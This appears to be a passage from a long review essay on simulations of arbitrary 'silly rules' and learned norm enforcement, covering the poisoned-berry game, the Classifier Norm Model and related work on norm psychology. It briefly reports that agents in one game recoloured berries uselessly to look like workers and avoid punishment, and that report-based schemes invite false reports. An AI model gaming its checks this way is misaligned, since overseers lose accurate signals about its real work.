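The benefit depends on members being unsure about θ. In the model, a member's belief about θ works like a tally of α punishers and β non-punishers. The member estimates θ as α/(α + β), and each new bystander adds 1 to either α or β. The simulations use a tally of 30:20 for a member with long experience of the group and 1.2:0.8 for one whose confidence has collapsed. Both tallies give an initial estimate of 0.6.

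| Starting tally | Estimate at the start | After one punisher | After one non-punisher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30:20 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 1.2:0.8 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.40 |

Meeting one non-punisher hardly changes the experienced member's estimate of θ, but it lowers the doubtful member's estimate below the threshold of one half. Even if θ is 0.6, 40% of doubtful members meet a non-punisher first. These members then expect to lose by staying and may quit immediately, depending on how much they value the chance to learn more. Those who quit never find out that their estimate was too low.

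Silly rules make these mistakes less likely because a member can see more bystanders before much is at stake. For the doubtful member, with θ at 0.6, the chance that its estimate is below one half falls from 40% after one bystander to about 17% after ten and about 2% after a hundred. At a density of 0.9, it meets ten bystanders in the time it would take to meet one without silly rules.

### Simulated groups in doubt

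Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated groups of 100 members to find out what happens when signalling lowers members' payoffs. They ran 1,000 groups for each combination of settings and varied the density of arbitrary rules between 0 and 0.95. They measured time by the expected number of important interactions, so that groups with different densities could be compared.

The first groups tested were stable, with 60% of members acting as punishers and everyone holding the confident 30:20 belief. In these groups, silly rules only did harm. As the signalling cost rose, groups with many silly rules shrank and collapsed more often than groups with few. At a cost of 0.02, or 2% of what a victim stands to gain or lose, the groups with the most silly rules collapsed rapidly, while those with the fewest kept their size throughout.

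A rough calculation shows why such a small loss matters. With θ = 0.6, a victim expects to gain 0.2 from an important interaction, and each member is the victim half the time, so membership brings 0.1 per important interaction. A punisher loses *c* in every interaction, or *c*/(1 − *d*) per important interaction. At *c* = 0.02, that is 0.02 in a group without silly rules, but 0.2 at a density of 0.9, twice what membership brings. The loss equals the benefit at a density of 0.8. Only punishers bear this loss, so silly rules that make it too large drive away the members who make the group worth staying in.

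The next experiment tested how the same groups responded to a scare. The share of punishers stayed at 60%, but members now held the weak 1.2:0.8 belief, as they might after unsettling news. When signalling reduced payoffs only slightly, about 75% of the groups with a silly-rule density of 0.9 still existed after 250 time steps, with an average size of about 50. Groups with fewer silly rules survived less often, and the survivors lost most of their members before they stabilised. Silly rules thus helped considerably, but even the groups at density 0.9 lost about half their members to a scare with no basis in fact. The survival test is also lenient, since a group counts as surviving as long as two members remain.

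The final simulations lowered the share of punishers to 40% but kept the members' weak initial belief that it was 60%. A victim in an important interaction could now expect to lose 0.2, so members were better off leaving. At a signalling cost of 0.0005, most of the high-density groups collapsed within a few time steps, while the low-density groups took much longer. A member typically meets four punishers among its first ten bystanders, which lowers its estimate from 60% to 43%. In a group without silly rules, it would need ten important interactions to learn as much.

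Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count the faster collapse as a benefit and call it adaptability. This makes sense in the model, where anyone can leave without penalty and do better outside. Collapse is less clearly good for people who have nowhere else to go, such as the residents of an isolated village. They might be better off if the group held together long enough to recruit more punishers, which the model doesn't allow because each member's type is fixed.

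I think the most important assumption is that punishers enforce every rule. A bystander who would object to a bare head would also object to theft, so members can learn how people would respond to theft by watching how they enforce the dress code. But a real community might be strict about dress and lax about fraud, and people who judged their safety by its silly rules would then be misled. The model also leaves out the burden of obeying silly rules, because the scofflaws who have to comply are outsiders whose losses don't count towards the group's welfare. The Awá men, by contrast, bear that burden themselves, spending hours a day on their arrows.

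### The poisoned berry

In the information model, members already know how to punish. Köster and colleagues removed this assumption by using reinforcement learners that start with random actions, see only coloured pixels, and have no concept of a rule or a punishment. To punish, such a learner has to discover that punishing brings reward, recognise whom to target, get within range and aim.

The agents live in a small two-dimensional world and eat berries, which come in 24 colours. Eight agents play at a time, drawn at random from a population of 12, and each has its own neural network. An episode lasts 1,000 steps. Berries are plentiful, so the agents don't compete for food. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes effect only 100 steps after an agent eats one, and from then on each berry it eats gives 1 point instead of 4. Poisoned agents look the same as healthy ones.

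Each agent can also fire a beam at others nearby. In some versions of the game, eating a berry of a forbidden colour marks the eater with a colour change that only the other agents can see. An agent gains reward by firing at a marked agent, which removes the mark, but loses a lot of reward by firing at an unmarked one.

| Event | Points for the acting agent | Points for the target |
|---|---|---|
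| Eats a berry when healthy | +4 | none |
| Eats a berry when poisoned | +1 | none |
| Fires at a marked agent | +15 | −35 |
| Fires at an unmarked agent | −20 | −35 |

If an agent believes that its target is marked with probability *p*, it can expect 15*p* − 20(1 − *p*) points from firing. This is positive only if *p* is above 20/35, or about 0.57, and the real threshold is somewhat higher because an agent isn't eating while it chases a target. Indiscriminate punishment therefore loses points. Every punishment also lowers the group's total score, by 20 points if the target is marked and 55 if it isn't.

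Köster and colleagues compared three conditions. In the "no rules" condition, no berry is forbidden and nobody is marked. The "important rule" condition forbids the poisonous berry. The "silly rule" condition forbids both the poisonous berry and one harmless berry, with the same mark and fine for each. They trained 15 populations in each of the two conditions with rules.

The important rules of the 2018 model protect other people, as a speed limit protects them from the driver, but the taboo on pink berries protects the agent that would have eaten one. An agent's own interest doesn't conflict with the group's here, unlike in the earlier river example, and an agent that understood the poison would avoid pink berries without any rule. The experiment therefore tests whether enforcement can help agents learn what is good for them, and it leaves open whether silly rules would help a group overcome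 free-riding.

### Why the agents can't learn about the poison alone

Without rules, the agents never learned to avoid the pink berry. The time they spent poisoned didn't fall at all during training.

Discounting is part of the reason. With the agents' discount factor of 0.99, the first point an agent loses from eating a pink berry, 100 steps later, counts for only about 0.37 of a point. But discounting alone isn't a full explanation, because avoiding the berry can still be well worthwhile. In a hypothetical case where a poisoned agent eats one berry every five steps for 100 steps and loses 3 points each time, the discounted loss is about 14 points, compared with a gain of 4 from the pink berry.

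The harder part is credit assignment, which means working out which past action led to a present reward. By the time the poison takes effect, the agent has eaten many other berries and perhaps met other agents several times, and any of these events might seem responsible. The networks also learn from stretches of experience only 100 steps long, so a pink berry and its first ill effect never appear in the same stretch. An agent could connect them only indirectly, through its running estimate of future reward.

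A fine solves this problem if it comes soon after an agent eats the berry. The fine is also large, at 35 points, so a berry worth 4 points isn't worth eating if the chance of being fined exceeds about 11%, and there are plenty of permitted berries to eat instead. With a taboo on the poisonous berry, agents soon spent less time poisoned than they did without rules. After the initial learning, the group's total reward was also higher, even after subtracting all the points lost through punishment.

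### What a second, pointless taboo added

For part of the training, groups with an extra taboo on a harmless berry did better still. Köster and colleagues divided the training, about a billion steps, into ten equal periods and compared total group reward under the two sets of rules. The groups with the extra taboo earned significantly more in the fourth, fifth and sixth periods, with *p*-values of 0.0005, 0.003 and 0.022. Correcting for ten comparisons lowers the threshold to 0.005, which leaves only the fourth and fifth periods significant. The gap in the fourth period was large, about 1.4 times the typical spread between populations. There was no significant advantage in the final four periods.

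The order in which agents acquired their skills explains this. They first stopped firing at unmarked agents, which quickly raised the group's reward. Then they became better at punishing marked agents, and successful punishments rose steeply. They started to avoid forbidden berries only after that, because agents couldn't learn to comply until others had learned to punish effectively. Punishments then declined because there were fewer violations.

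The extra taboo helps agents learn to punish violators sooner. Early in training, agents in the silly-rule condition ate more forbidden berries because twice as many kinds were forbidden. More agents were therefore marked as violators, which gave the others more practice at catching them. Fines became faster and more reliable, so violators learned sooner what to avoid. Poisoning fell faster than under the important rule alone and reached a lower level. Late in training, agents with two taboos ate fewer forbidden berries in total than agents with one.

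The skill of punishing carries over from one rule to another, but agents have to learn to comply with each rule separately. Learning to avoid green berries doesn't teach an agent to avoid pink ones, but once it has learned to chase and hit a marked player, it can do so whatever that player ate. Practice on a pointless rule can therefore help agents enforce a useful one. Köster and colleagues point out in a blog post that this effect appears only in a simulation that includes learning, because a standard game-theoretic model treats punishment as a single move that players can't get better at.

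To check what individual agents had learned, the experimenters copied them at 20 points in training and put each copy, which no longer learned, in an otherwise empty room with either a berry or another player. They recorded how many steps, up to 30, each copy took to eat the berry or fire at the player. Agents learned to avoid the pink berry in both conditions with rules, but not in the no-rules condition. Agents trained with the silly rule avoided the pink berry more and punished a marked player more readily than agents trained under the important rule alone. The agents had never been in such a room, so this is fairly good evidence that they had learned to respond to the objects themselves rather than relying on the crowded setting.

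Köster and colleagues also looked for a link between early punishment and later health. Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more in the first fifth of training spent less time poisoned in the second fifth (a correlation of −0.79). Among the silly-rule populations, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be chance. The tests in the empty room gave similar correlations of −0.86 and −0.46, respectively. The correlations may be weaker for the silly-rule populations because nearly all of them punished a lot early on and were poisoned little later, so they varied less.

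The evidence that the extra taboo caused the gain is stronger than the evidence for how it did so. The experimenters controlled which populations had the extra taboo, and nothing else differed systematically between them. The explanation that agents got better at punishing through practice rests on the order of events and on correlations between populations. More punishment also gives violators more experience of being punished, and comparing these three conditions doesn't separate that from the punishers' improvement. Still, the practice explanation fits the order of events well, and the empty-room tests show directly that agents trained with the silly rule were more ready to punish.

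### What the environment supplied

The agents learned to enforce and obey rules, but the experimenters chose the forbidden berries in advance, and the environment marked every violator without error. Köster and colleagues compare this to medieval Iceland, where an official called the law speaker could publicly declare acts unlawful and citizen juries could declare people outlaws. There were no public enforcers, so citizens had to shun outlaws themselves, and they were free to take outlaws' property or even kill them. The comparison fits in that both systems classify behaviour centrally and leave enforcement to individuals. However, Icelandic juries could make mistakes and people could dispute their verdicts, and neither is possible in the berry world.

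The result depends heavily on the mark. It looks the same whichever forbidden berry an agent has eaten, so practice enforcing one rule transfers completely to the other. In human life, recognising a violation is often the hard part. Someone who is quick to notice a breach of the dress code has learned little about detecting false accounts. If each violation left a different sign, punishers would have to learn each sign separately, and I would expect the silly rule to help less. The information model has a similar weakness, because it too depends entirely on enforcement carrying over from silly rules to important ones.

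Köster and colleagues also built in the reward for punishing, which they call "hefty". They conjecture that agents would learn to punish non-punishers too if the environment marked those who let a violation pass, but the simulation doesn't include this. They don't claim to have explained why human societies have silly rules. That would require showing that the benefit to the group isn't outweighed by the effort individuals save by ignoring those rules. They also note that a population of 12 is too small to represent a human society, and that the dynamics still need to be tested in larger populations.

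The benefit is brief. If a silly rule helps only while agents are learning, a society whose members have all learned to punish should be able to drop it. The rule might stay useful because children and newcomers are always learning, but the experiment doesn't test this, since each population starts from nothing and has no newcomers. The information model gives a different reason for a settled group to keep silly rules, which is that they help protect it against future doubts, but the model's baseline shows that they leave the group worse off in the meantime.

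### Later work

No independent team appears to have repeated either simulation. Some later research uses the idea of silly rules without testing whether they benefit anyone.

In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), three agents with different roles inferred norms by watching one another, without punishment to guide them, and complied with the norms they thought might hold. Each agent took the others' compliance as evidence that a norm existed, so their guesses reinforced one another until they agreed on a shared set. Many of these norms served no function. The paper attributes this to an internal penalty that agents incurred whenever they violated a norm, which can keep even harmful norms in place. Silly norms can therefore arise without anyone imposing them, which neither of the founding studies shows. But here they seem to be a by-product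 of agents complying too readily, and the paper expects more beneficial norms from agents that are more strategic about compliance.

*Reading the Room* (2026) uses 48 silly norms to test whether language models can learn a community's rules, because models can't already know such norms from their training data. The test provides no evidence about whether silly norms help the group that enforces them.

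The claim that arbitrary rules help a group therefore rests on two mechanisms, information and practice, with one model of each. I find the information argument convincing within its limited scope, because the mathematics is simple and the assumptions are easy to see. The practice argument is more surprising and depends more on details of one environment, such as the identical marks and the size of the fine.

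### Machines among silly rules

If silly rules carry information, it matters whether AI systems help enforce them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what would happen if large numbers of machines that ignore silly rules joined a human group, as self-driving cars might join human drivers on the highway. They suggest the effect might be like lowering the density of silly rules, which would give people less to observe, but they leave the question open.

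Robots that ignore silly rules could mislead people about the group, which would be worse than just giving them less information. Suppose 60% of human bystanders are punishers and three in ten bystanders are now robots, which always step in to prevent real harm but never react to a breach of the dress code. Bystanders now respond to 72% of violations of important rules, up from 60%, so people are safer. But they respond to only 42% of dress code breaches. Someone who judges the group mainly by its silly rules would conclude that most bystanders don't enforce anything, and might leave the group even though it had improved. People could avoid this mistake by learning to judge robots separately, which seems likely if robots are easy to recognise.

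Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wonder whether a silly rule would change its meaning once robots enforced it, and lose some of its value as a signal. This seems plausible to me. When a human bystander objects to a bare head, others learn something about that person's willingness to act, but a robot's objection shows only how someone programmed or trained it, unless people can also rely on the robot to object to theft.

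### Two mistakes about rules

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that AI systems need to be able to distinguish silly rules from important ones, however they treat the silly ones, and describe two mistakes that could follow if they can't.

An agent can go wrong by assuming that all rules are equally likely to differ from place to place. Important rules serve a purpose, so they tend to change only for a reason, whereas silly rules can vary for no reason. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a delivery robot has learned equal numbers of important and silly rules in one town, and that another town shares 90% of the important ones but only 20% of the silly ones. A robot that lumps them together would expect any given rule to carry over with a probability of 55%. It would be too confident that the new town has the same dress code and not confident enough that it has speed limits.

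The other mistake is to treat every enforced rule as equally important to people. This does no harm when the system can easily follow all the rules, but it can when following them all is very hard. For example, a hospital robot might have to greet staff in order of seniority and deliver medicines on time. If a power cut leaves it with enough battery for only half its duties, it should drop the greetings and deliver the medicines. If it cuts back equally on everything, it skips half the medicines.

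The penalty for wrongful acts described earlier, which grows with the probability that the community would condemn an action, doesn't prevent this mistake. If people condemn a wrong greeting as reliably as a late dose, the robot gives both the same weight. Adding the severity of the punishment might not help either, since communities can punish breaches of silly rules harshly. The berry game is an extreme case because both taboos bring the same mark and the same 35-point fine, so an agent that hasn't worked out the effects of the poison can't tell them apart. To know which rule to give up in an emergency, a system needs to know what would happen to people if nobody followed each rule.

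## Agents that learn what their group punishes

In the poisoned-berry game, the experimenters decided which berries to forbid. The Classifier Norm Model, which Vinitsky and colleagues published in 2021 and revised in 2022, starts with no rules. Its agents can fire a beam at one another for any reason. Each agent learns what its group tends to punish from a public record of who fired at whom, and it earns a small internal reward for punishing the same things. An act counts as a violation only if the group has punished similar acts before.

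### The public record

An agent has a "sanctioning opportunity" whenever another agent is within range of its beam. For each opportunity, the record shows which agent could have punished which, what the potential punisher saw, and whether it fired. Every agent receives the whole record, including events on the far side of the map. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to gossip, or to a database that self-driving cars might share.

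A single image represents what the punisher saw just before its decision. One image can be enough because agents carry visible traces of their recent actions, like a child with chocolate on his face after stealing a cookie.

Each agent trains its own classifier, a neural network that takes in such an image *c* and outputs Ψ(*c*), the predicted probability that the group would punish. Let *z* be 1 if the agent in the record fired and 0 if it held fire, and let *M* be the number of opportunities. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss

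*L* = −(1/*M*) Σ [*z* log Ψ(*c*) + (1 − *z*) log(1 − Ψ(*c*))].

Confident mistakes raise the loss most. If the classifier outputs 0.9, the case adds about 0.1 to the sum when the agent fired and 2.3 when it didn't.

Agents punish far less often than they refrain from punishing, so a classifier could do well on this formula by always predicting approval. In practice, Vinitsky and colleagues train on samples of 32 punished and 1,024 unpunished cases and average the loss over each kind separately, which gives both kinds equal weight. The ideal output is then above one half whenever agents punish at an above-average rate in the situation the image shows, even if that rate is low.

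Suppose half of all opportunities involve a grey agent and half a red one, and agents fire at 3% of the grey ones and 1% of the red ones. Grey agents make up 75% of the punished cases and about 49% of the unpunished ones, so the ideal output for a grey agent is 0.75/(0.75 + 0.49), or about 0.6. For a red agent it is about 0.33. The classifier would therefore label grey agents as violators even though the group does not fire at them 97% of the time.

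### A reward for punishing with the group

The classifier only makes predictions. The motive to act on them comes from a "pseudoreward", which the designers add to whatever the agent earns in the game:

| What the agent does | Classifier's output | Pseudoreward Ω |
|---|---|---|
| Fires | Ψ(*c*) ≥ 0.5 | +α |
| Fires | Ψ(*c*) < 0.5 | −β |
| Does not fire | any | 0 |

The agent then learns a policy that maximises the discounted sum of its game reward and Ω. In the main experiments β is twice α, which discourages indiscriminate firing. If a share *q* of an agent's shots agree with its classifier, it earns on average

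*q*α − (1 − *q*)β = α(3*q* − 2)

per shot, so firing at everyone pays only if more than two thirds of the shots agree. With α at 0.2 and β at 0.4, an agent loses 0.04 per shot when 60% of its shots agree and gains 0.08 when 80% do. These sums leave out the other effects of firing. An agent can't move while it fires, but a hit can also clear a rival away from food.

An agent that never punishes anyone receives no pseudoreward and no penalty. The module also doesn't reward agents for complying. If agents comply, they do so to avoid being hit. The first hit freezes an agent for 25 steps and leaves a mark. If the agent is hit again before the mark fades, it loses 10 points and is removed from the game for another 25 steps.

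### Two games with more than one way to cooperate

Vinitsky and colleagues tested the model in two games where agents have to work and agree on which work to do. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, 16 agents share 384 sites that grow red, green or blue berries. Any agent can replant a site in another colour. Berries ripen faster when more sites share their colour, so the group does best by planting just one colour. Half the agents prefer red and half prefer green, and each gets 2 points for a berry of its preferred colour and 1 for any other. The agents therefore have conflicting interests over which colour to plant, and each has an incentive to eat while others plant.

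*Clean Up with Startup Problem* adds a second kind of pollution to the river game described earlier. Apples grow faster the more one kind outweighs the other. Agents that clean both kinds equally are no better off than if they had cleaned nothing.

In both games an agent takes on the colour of the work it last did and tends to turn grey when it eats without working, so free-riders are easy to spot. In an earlier version of *Allelopathic Harvest*, agents learned to recolour berries rapidly, even when this wasn't useful work, so that others would not mistake them for free-riders and punish them. The designers then changed the game so that agents keep their colour for longer as one berry comes to dominate.

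The comparison groups used the same learning algorithm without the pseudoreward. Over 20 runs of *Allelopathic Harvest*, groups with the module planted their most common colour at more than half the sites on average, and they earned more than the comparison groups even after losses from punishment. Over 10 runs of *Clean Up with Startup Problem*, they favoured one kind of pollution over the other and again earned more. These returns exclude the pseudoreward for punishing, so the gain comes from berries and apples.

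Individual runs varied a lot around the average. If one colour had half the sites and the other two split the rest, berries would ripen only about an eighth faster than with an even mix. Most of the benefit in *Allelopathic Harvest* therefore probably came from runs that went much further towards a single colour. One run later returned to complete free-riding.

The module raised returns without reducing the amount of punishment. Agents fired about as often with it as without it in *Allelopathic Harvest*, and more often in *Clean Up with Startup Problem*. The module did change whom they hit. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, it widened two gaps in the risk of punishment, one between grey agents and those planting the dominant colour, and the other between agents planting the second most common colour and those planting the dominant one. Both gaps give a learner a reason to plant what most others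 plant.

### The bandwagon effect and the blue berries

Early in training, agents fire more or less at random, but some kinds of agent happen to get hit slightly more often than others. The classifiers learn this difference, and the pseudoreward then encourages every agent to hit those kinds more. The difference grows, the classifiers become more accurate, and agents learn to avoid the conduct that gets them hit. Vinitsky and colleagues call this a bandwagon effect. Weighting punished and unpunished cases equally probably helps it start, because a classifier that labelled a kind of agent as violators only after most of them were punished might never do so.

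This process can spread any pattern, and some groups settled on planting blue berries, which no agent prefers. If agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish those who don't plant, the classifiers learn to classify planting blue as approved. A rough estimate of the reward they lose assumes that agents eat every berry as it ripens, share the berries equally and don't pick out their favourites, and it ignores the time they spend planting and punishing.

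| What the group plants | Berries, relative to an even mix | Points per berry, red-lovers | Points per berry, green-lovers | Group reward, relative units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An even mix | 1 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| All red | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4.5 |
| All green | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4.5 |
| All blue | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

A group that plants only blue earns more than twice as much as one that never agrees on a colour. But it earns a third less than it would with red or green, and no agent gains anything from having blue instead. An agent can't fix this alone, because a few red sites in a field of blue ripen very slowly and the agent that plants them gets punished for it. The norm helped the group overcome this same slow start with blue, but the slow start now makes it hard to switch to a better norm.

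Vinitsky and colleagues found that groups drifted slightly more from blue than from other colours, possibly because no agent prefers blue. They say they can't fully explain how the model selects a norm, and that in some games it might select only harmful or deeply unfair ones. They consider that possibility an advantage for modelling human societies, which have many bad norms. It is a drawback for anyone who wants to build well-behaved machines this way, because neither the classifier nor the pseudoreward accounts for anyone's welfare.

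### Removing parts of the model

In further tests, Vinitsky and colleagues changed one part of the model at a time and ran the pollution game ten times for each change.

In one version, the classifier learned only from punishments that the agent itself had observed. Groups using this version still did better than the comparison groups, but not as well as groups using the full public record. Each agent had fewer examples to learn from, which may have made it less accurate at predicting what the group would punish. This result matters outside the game because few real communities keep a complete record of who disapproved of what.

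Another version set both pseudorewards to 0.9, instead of a reward of 1 for agreeing with the classifier and a penalty of 2 for going against it. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of the comparison groups. An apple is worth 1 point, so an agent could now gain 0.1 by hitting an innocent rival to get an apple, where previously it would have lost 1. The change lowered both the penalty and its ratio to the reward, so the test doesn't show which mattered.

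The most serious failure occurred when the classifier kept learning: returns rose sharply at first and then quickly fell. In the main experiments, the designers stopped training the classifier after 50 million steps in the pollution game and 100 million in the berry game.

Vinitsky and colleagues offer two possible reasons. As free-riding disappears, the classifier gets no more examples of it and may forget that the group disapproves of it, so free-riding can return. Alternatively, agents may keep firing at cooperators by accident while they explore, and once few free-riders are left, these accidents teach the classifier that the group punishes cooperation. The equal weighting could make the second problem worse, because a few accidental shots would count as much as a thousand cases where agents didn't fire. The experiments don't show which explanation is right.

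### What freezing does to a norm

The designers chose when to freeze the classifier by running the agents without a freeze and noting when its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on punished and on unpunished cases) passed 90%. This criterion measures how well an agent predicts its group's punishments, not whether those punishments are good, so a group converging on blue berries could meet it as easily as one converging on red.

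After the freeze, agents can still change what they do, but the module keeps rewarding them for enforcing the old norm. If a group had settled on red berries and a disease later made them worthless, the agents would need to switch to green. But each would still earn α for hitting any agent that tried to switch.

This weakens one reason for learning from public sanctions. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that a record of honking could help self-driving cars adapt to different cities' driving customs. A car whose classifier stopped learning in one city couldn't use the record in the next. The earlier principle of continual adaptation also requires a classifier that can keep learning, and this model lacks a working one.

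*The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* warns that a machine that can't keep up with changing norms may help obsolete ones persist. Training it on old material adds to the problem. For example, one proposed method trains agents on children's stories, but even stories from ten years ago may reflect ideas about parenting that have since gone out of fashion.

People seem to manage better. In *Learning how to behave* (2021), participants who had learned one norm adapted to a new one in every case but one, where the old norm involved actively harming others. They also learned norms about actions faster than norms about omissions. Free-riding is an omission, but the games make it visible by turning free-riders grey. A classifier that works from single images would be much worse at detecting omissions that leave no trace, such as failing to return a favour. Vinitsky and colleagues acknowledge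 that the model can learn only norms with a visible cue, and suggest that short video clips might let it learn more.

### Where the motive to punish comes from

One of Hadfield and Weingast's questions is why members of a group would punish the same things. The Classifier Norm Model answers it well, at least for simple games. It doesn't explain why members would punish at all, because its designers built in the motive to punish. The poisoned-berry game also has this motive built in, but in a different way.

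| | Poisoned-berry game | Classifier Norm Model |
|---|---|---|
| What makes something a violation | The experimenters' list of forbidden berries | The group's past punishments |
| Reward for punishing a violator | 15 points | α (0.2 or 1 point) |
| Loss for punishing anyone else | 20 points | β (0.4 or 2 points) |
| Share of shots that must be right to break even | 57% | 67% |

In an earlier version of the berry study, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2020), the punisher loses 20 points for using the beam and gains the 35 that the violator loses. The net reward of 15 points is therefore a kind of bounty. Köster and colleagues are less definite in the 2022 paper, where they say the reward could model either an intrinsic or an extrinsic motive.

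If the reward represents a bounty, selfish agents have a good reason to punish, but somebody has to make sure that they collect it only for punishing real violators. The environment does this without error in the berry game, but a human society would need courts or something like them. If the reward instead represents a taste for punishing, Hadfield and Weingast's objection that such a taste is hard to explain applies.

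The pseudoreward is clearly a taste, and it has the same problem. Suppose several companies each run some of the cars on a road and care only about their own passengers' journey times. If enforcing norms takes any time, each company would do better to set α to zero in its own cars and leave enforcement to the others. The experiments don't test this, since they compare groups in which every agent has the module with groups in which none does.

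*Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025) discusses two standard remedies. One is a "metanorm" of punishing those who fail to punish violations. The other is indirect reciprocity, where people's treatment of others affects how third parties treat them, so nobody has to give up anything to punish. The Classifier Norm Model couldn't develop a metanorm in these games because an agent that lets a violation pass doesn't change colour, so the classifier can't recognise it.

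Both simulations assume a motive to punish and study what follows from it, so neither explains why agents enforce norms. But the Classifier Norm Model assumes a weaker motive than it would take to get peaceful agents to start punishing. In *Allelopathic Harvest*, agents without the module fired just as often, presumably because hitting rivals gave them better access to berries, so the module mostly redirected punishment that agents already had selfish reasons to deliver. A designer who controls all the agents, or a regulator who can require the module in every car, also doesn't need to know how the motive would have evolved.

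Leibo and colleagues try to explain enforcement without a special motive for it. In their 2024 theory, people learn from those around them how to sanction, and even which events should make them angry. A newcomer to a group follows precedent, first adopting its norms and later enforcing them. This explains why enforcement continues in a group that already has it, but not how it would start in a group without it.

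In the 2026 version of the theory, Leibo and colleagues add that standard reinforcement learning has trouble explaining how people learn norms from sanctions on others. The Classifier Norm Model partly addresses this problem, because its agents learn from punishments of others and each agent's policy receives its classifier's output. But that output concerns whether to punish the agent in view. To learn to comply, an agent still has to discover that its own conduct gets it punished.

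### Do people have a norm module?

The model's design resembles a 2006 theory by the philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich, in which people are born with two mechanisms specialised for norms. One detects norms in the local culture and works out their content. The other stores those norms, motivates the person to comply with them, detects violations and motivates punishment. The classifier does roughly the first job, and the pseudoreward does part of the second.

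Agents with the classifier differ from people mainly in why they comply with norms. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* describes intrinsic motivation as complying with a norm, and making others comply, as an end in itself. It suggests measuring this by how much a person's compliance depends on outside rewards. By that standard, the agents are intrinsically motivated to punish but comply only for instrumental reasons. They would stop planting if nobody could hit them, whereas people often follow norms when nobody is watching.

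People who think humans have an inborn capacity for norms point out that all known societies have norms and that children respond to them early. Three-year-olds protest when a puppet does something differently from an adult, and six-year-olds will give up something of their own to punish unfair sharing between others. In laboratory games, some adults pay to punish strangers even when the strangers will never know about it.

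Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, argues that this evidence doesn't require an inborn faculty. Societies with similar problems could have arrived at norms independently, and reading is important in many societies though no one is born with a reading module. Early development would be good evidence for an inborn faculty only if children showed the ability before they could have learned it, but young children get plenty of praise, scolding and comment from adults. She also cites studies in which people rated faces or music and then learned whether others agreed with them. Agreement activated the same reward system in the brain as food or money, which suggests that general-purpose learning is involved.

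Heyes accepts that people have an intrinsic motive to punish but doubts that it is specific to norms. Mice and rats will work for the chance to fight, so the pleasure of aggression may be much older than human society. She also thinks laboratory games exaggerate how often people punish others when doing so leaves them worse off, because the experimenter is always watching. Outside the laboratory, people in Western countries seldom punish in this way on behalf of strangers when nobody is looking, and people in small-scale societies seldom do unless someone has seriously harmed them or their relatives.

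Heyes's alternative begins with learning processes that people share with many animals. A child finds familiar behaviour pleasant and unexpected behaviour slightly unpleasant, and reacts accordingly. Adults reward some of these reactions, and the child repeats them. Later, by talking with other people, the child learns to think explicitly in terms of rules. Heyes calls this ability a "cognitive gadget", a specialised way of thinking that people inherit through culture, as they do reading.

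Monsó and Moore (2023), in *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals*, reply that Heyes's account leaves it unclear who counts as following norms. If learned conformity is enough, fruit flies might qualify, since females copy one another's choice of mates and so create local traditions. If explicit talk about rules is necessary, Heyes has to explain how people moved from "I do not like your behavior" to "Your behavior is inappropriate", which appeals to a standard beyond the speaker's own feelings. A defender of an inborn faculty can say that people evolved to think this way, but Heyes needs a cultural history that doesn't already assume the concept of such a standard, and Monsó and Moore find none in her article.

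The simulations can't settle this dispute. The success of the Classifier Norm Model shows that a built-in module can produce enforcement, but not that people have one. The failure of the comparison groups isn't evidence against Heyes either. Those agents had only general-purpose learning, but they also started in a world where nobody knew any norms. A child grows up among adults who already enforce norms and reward the child for joining in. A fairer test of her view would put an agent with only general-purpose learning into a group that already has norms and see whether it learns to enforce them.

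Some recent evidence suggests that people learn how to punish by watching others. Désilets, Brisson and colleagues (2026), in *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation*, asked 314 people in Quebec how they would react to various breaches of norms, such as swearing at a children's daycare. At first, participants said they would do nothing in 73% of cases. They then saw how others had responded to 22 different breaches, and 15 of those responses were the same kind of punishment, such as gossip. When participants returned to the original cases, they chose that punishment more often than before.

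This supports the idea that people extract a general pattern from others' sanctions, since participants applied the pattern to violations they hadn't seen anyone react to. But participants only said what they would do, and 293 of them were women, so the study is weak evidence about how people in general behave. They also learned how their group punishes, which the classifier doesn't learn because the agents in the simulations have only one way to punish.

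### Language models and later work

Language-model agents may not need a built-in reward for punishing. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (2025), agents with assigned personalities and instructions to reason about other people's minds saw someone behave selfishly. When others could observe their decision, 64.8% punished, compared with 48.9% when the decision was private. The paper attributes the difference to concern for reputation and the private punishment to a strong intrinsic motive. But the private figure is hard to interpret because the models learned from human writing, which includes many stories about justice and descriptions of experiments like this one. The agents may be continuing a familiar pattern, in which case their behaviour would fit the theory of Leibo and colleagues better than a theory of inborn motives.

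Two projects from 2026 each cover part of what the Classifier Norm Model does. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) studies language-model agents that compete for rewards and can report one another. In its simplest version, a single report removes an agent and prevents it from earning further rewards. This gives competitors a reason to make false reports, and the paper goes on to examine more robust mechanisms. The agents read the norms in their instructions, and a separate procedure determines whether they have broken them, so the project studies how to get agents to enforce rules they already know.

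In *NormGym* (2026), an agent still learns a norm, but the designers choose it beforehand instead of letting it emerge. The agent is a newcomer to a grid world whose residents follow a hidden norm, such as a limit on who may enter a certain area, and it has to infer the norm from what the residents do and whom they sanction. No published successor appears to let a group of agents develop both the content of its norms and the willingness to enforce them.

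## How conventions form and how newcomers pick them up

In the poisoned-berry game and the Classifier Norm Model, agents punish because the designers reward them for it. Conventions, such as driving on the left, can persist without that reward. But the group first has to agree on a side, and some drivers may prefer the right.

### Learners with conflicting tastes

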